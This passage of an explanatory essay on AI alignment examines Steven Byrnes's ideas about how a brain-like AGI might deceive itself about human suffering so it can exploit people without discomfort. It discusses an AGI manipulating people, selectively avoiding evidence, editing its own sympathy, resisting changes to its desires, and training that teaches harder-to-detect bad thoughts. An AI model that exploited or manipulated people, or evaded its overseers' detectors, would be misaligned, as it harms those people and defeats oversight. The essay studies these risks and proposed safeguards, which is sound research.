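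How far the belief has to fall matters too. Meat eating is probably the closest human parallel, and the students waiting for roast beef lowered their ratings of the animal's mind by only about 5 percent of the scale. A drop that small would change the AGI's decision only if the AGI was already close to the break-even point, for instance if its belief fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Many small drops could add up to a large one, but the meat experiments don't show whether they do.

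An AGI that could easily repair the harm it did might have little reason to deceive itself. If it could fully compensate its victims by giving up 2 points, so that they no longer suffered, it would end up with 3 points at full belief, slightly more than the 2.6 it would get by deceiving itself.

### An AGI with no sympathy

The first premise is a proposal for how to build an AGI, not a prediction of what will be built. Byrnes worries about a scenario in which programmers have made a brain-like AGI without human-like social drives, and it lies and cheats with no concern for anyone. He thinks indifference needs no special explanation, because people are indifferent to countless things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

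Some researchers expect sympathy to emerge without anyone designing it. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of how brains learn to predict rewards, so evolution did not have to create it separately. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that another person's pain is not very similar to one's own, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, this section's argument applies to many more kinds of AGI.

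An AGI with no sympathy could exploit people while judging their minds accurately. It would have good reason to, since knowing what people fear and want makes them easier to manipulate. In the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes sociopathy largely to weak sympathy and approval rewards. A sociopath can likewise know that a victim is in pain and carry on, so an AGI's accurate beliefs about people would not be evidence that it was safe.

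An AGI with sympathy might also feel little discomfort about exploiting people. Byrnes thinks the brain recognizes other people partly through built-in detectors for things like faces, voices and touch, and learns from these direct encounters to feel sympathy for people who are absent. News of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from such encounters, which may be why it moves people less. An AGI that managed a million workers through a database might feel hardly anything about them, and so have no discomfort to ease by thinking less of them.

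Sympathy could be the AGI's reason for overriding people's wishes. Byrnes fears that an AGI with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximize pleasure, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might also hurt one group to help a larger one. In either case, it could believe its victims had full human feelings and justify the harm by its good purpose.

### How desires could bend beliefs

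If rewards don't directly change beliefs, an AGI can't simply decide that people feel nothing. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes points out that people don't keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. When they see that there is no cash, they believe it, however much they would like to be rich.

But people can choose which evidence they look at. Byrnes describes someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent, so they search for news about violent socialists, read the first fifty stories, and avoid thinking about how one-sided the search was. Their brain then learns from the evidence in the normal way and arrives at a sincere belief. An AGI could similarly read its workers' output figures every day and never read their complaints.

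A second mechanism is that people pursue a line of thought for longer when it is pleasant. They enjoy looking for ways to bring about something they want, because the hoped-for result makes each thought more appealing. Looking for evidence of something they dread is unpleasant, so they give up early. An AGI that dreaded learning that its workers were miserable might stop investigating as soon as it had any reason to.

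Such biases are weaker when mistakes hurt whoever makes them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong, but self-deception about politics is common because an individual rarely suffers for it. An AGI that exploited people would be worse off if it misjudged whether they could organize a strike or switch it off, but it might lose nothing by misjudging how lonely they were. So its view of people's agency would probably stay accurate while its view of their experience became less accurate, as may have happened among slaveholders.

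In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes also argues that an AGI that wants humans to flourish would not deceive itself by altering itself to believe falsely that they were flourishing. He compares it to someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person would not arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge the idea by what they care about now, and the false belief would not save the moon. A commenter replied that humans fail at this all the time.

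Both can be right, because the moon lover is considering an explicit plan for self-deception, and most people who deceive themselves have no such plan. They skip one article and then another, and each choice seems harmless. An AGI that cared about people would probably reject a proposal to stop believing that they suffer, but it might never consider the question that explicitly.

Unlike people, an AGI might also be able to edit its own program to turn down its sympathy, which would bring relief without requiring any false belief. Byrnes expects an AGI to resist most changes to its desires, just as someone leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. This protects sympathy only if the AGI cares about what happens to people, rather than merely disliking the feeling. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*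 illustrates the second case with someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. Wearing a mask solves the problem because the person objects only to the smell.

### Whether knowing more about people would help

A very capable AGI would know far more about human minds than any slaveholder or meat eater, and would find it harder to believe that people feel little. Byrnes guesses that any practical AGI would be prone to some motivated reasoning, because an AI that can direct its own attention can also direct it badly. But he expects a smart enough AGI to notice that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct the bias.

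Those habits may not extend to beliefs that are useful to get wrong. Intelligence also helps in finding excuses, and a well-informed AGI could find partly true ones. It might point out that people adapt to hardship, that many workers report being satisfied, or that nobody has a settled theory of consciousness. It could also redefine its terms. Byrnes thinks people's feelings affect how they define concepts, so someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. An AGI could similarly accept every fact about human pain and still decide that the pain doesn't count as suffering in the sense that matters.

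Sympathy can also be completely independent of knowledge. Someone can know that a garden spider is harmless and still panic at the sight of it. In the comments on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes says that the reverse also happens, when people have an accurate picture of others' feelings but it barely affects what they want. In the toy example, the AGI's belief would stay at 1 while the strength of its sympathy fell from 8 to 2.4, and the total would again be +2.6. If asked whether people can suffer, this AGI would still give a correct and reassuring answer.

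### Whether the change would remove a restraint

If an AGI did come to feel less for people, Byrnes's theory gives a reason to expect the change to last. He thinks desires survive only as long as they predict rewards. So an AGI that stopped feeling anything when people suffered would gradually stop wanting to prevent their suffering, even after it no longer needed an excuse for harming them.

The change could also reverse. Byrnes notes that some people see bees as little machines until they read a blog post, or until their friends begin to care about bees. Similarly, an AGI might regain sympathy for the people it exploited if it talked with them, though it would have a motive to avoid them.

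The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that recognizing someone as human does much to stop people from mistreating them. In *Humanism*, she argues that writers often overstate how much cruelty dehumanization explains, and that the social situation explains many cases better. If the same is true of AGIs, an AGI with an accurate and even vivid view of people might still mistreat them, and protecting that view would achieve less than the argument suggests.

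Approval Reward might provide a separate restraint, because an AGI that took pride in being kind would not want to see itself as an exploiter. Byrnes long wondered whether this would survive if the AGI became too powerful to catch or punish. In a dialogue he wrote on the question, a pessimist argues that people behave well because they might get caught, and go astray when they have unchecked power. An optimist answers that people can take pride in a virtue when nobody is watching, and that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, "stayed pretty sane and humble". Byrnes concludes that some motives can withstand extreme inequality of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way.

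### Design choices

One obvious safeguard is to keep the AGI's rewards from shaping its beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that penalizing an AI whenever a detector flags a bad thought partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Sympathy resembles such a detector, since it penalizes the AGI when it thinks that someone is suffering. If the penalty could reshape the AGI's beliefs, training would favor ways of thinking about people that avoid it.

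In Byrnes's design, the penalty changes only the AGI's desires, while its beliefs depend on the evidence, so the penalty can't directly cause mind denial. But he later added that if the AGI happened to think in a way that avoided the penalty, the reward system would still reinforce that way of thinking. The AGI could also still choose which evidence to look at, so he doesn't consider separating desires from beliefs a complete solution.

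Current language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way. A commenter suggested gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts of a network a training signal can change, so that these penalties would change only the parts responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parts may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

Another approach is to reward accuracy. In a comment on *Valence & Beliefs*, Carl Shulman proposed training AIs to do well in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. This should work for questions whose answers can be checked, such as how many workers will quit next month. It would help less with how much the workers suffer, because no one can check the answer. The economists' prize for accuracy could not be used to study mind denial for the same reason.

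Programmers could also block some of the excuses. Byrnes suggests setting the AGI to see everyone as a friend, which would remove spite and prevent it from excusing harm by treating its victims as enemies. He isn't sure this is safe, because an AGI that lacked an emotion might be worse at understanding it in others. This setting would also leave open the other four ways of avoiding sympathy, and an AGI that couldn't blame its victims might be more inclined to deny their feelings. Byrnes also suggests making it rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, which would counteract looking away, the easiest way of avoiding sympathy.

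It is less clear how strong to make the sympathy. Too little would have no effect, and Byrnes expects that too much would lead the AGI to force pleasure on everyone. Stronger sympathy would also give the AGI more to gain from denial, as in the toy example.

Byrnes's favorite plan is to build an AGI that hates being confused and takes pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. An AGI like that might find avoiding evidence of suffering more unpleasant than facing it. He says he expects the plan to fail but that the alternatives seem worse.

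Programmers would also have to decide whether the AGI's gut reactions to people should keep changing after training. If the reactions keep changing, the AGI may learn to exploit flaws in whatever signal it learns from, and it could gradually lose its sympathy. If the programmers freeze them, the reactions may stop making sense as the AGI's understanding of the world changes, and the AGI might no longer recognize a person as one. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards letting the reactions change, as they do in humans.
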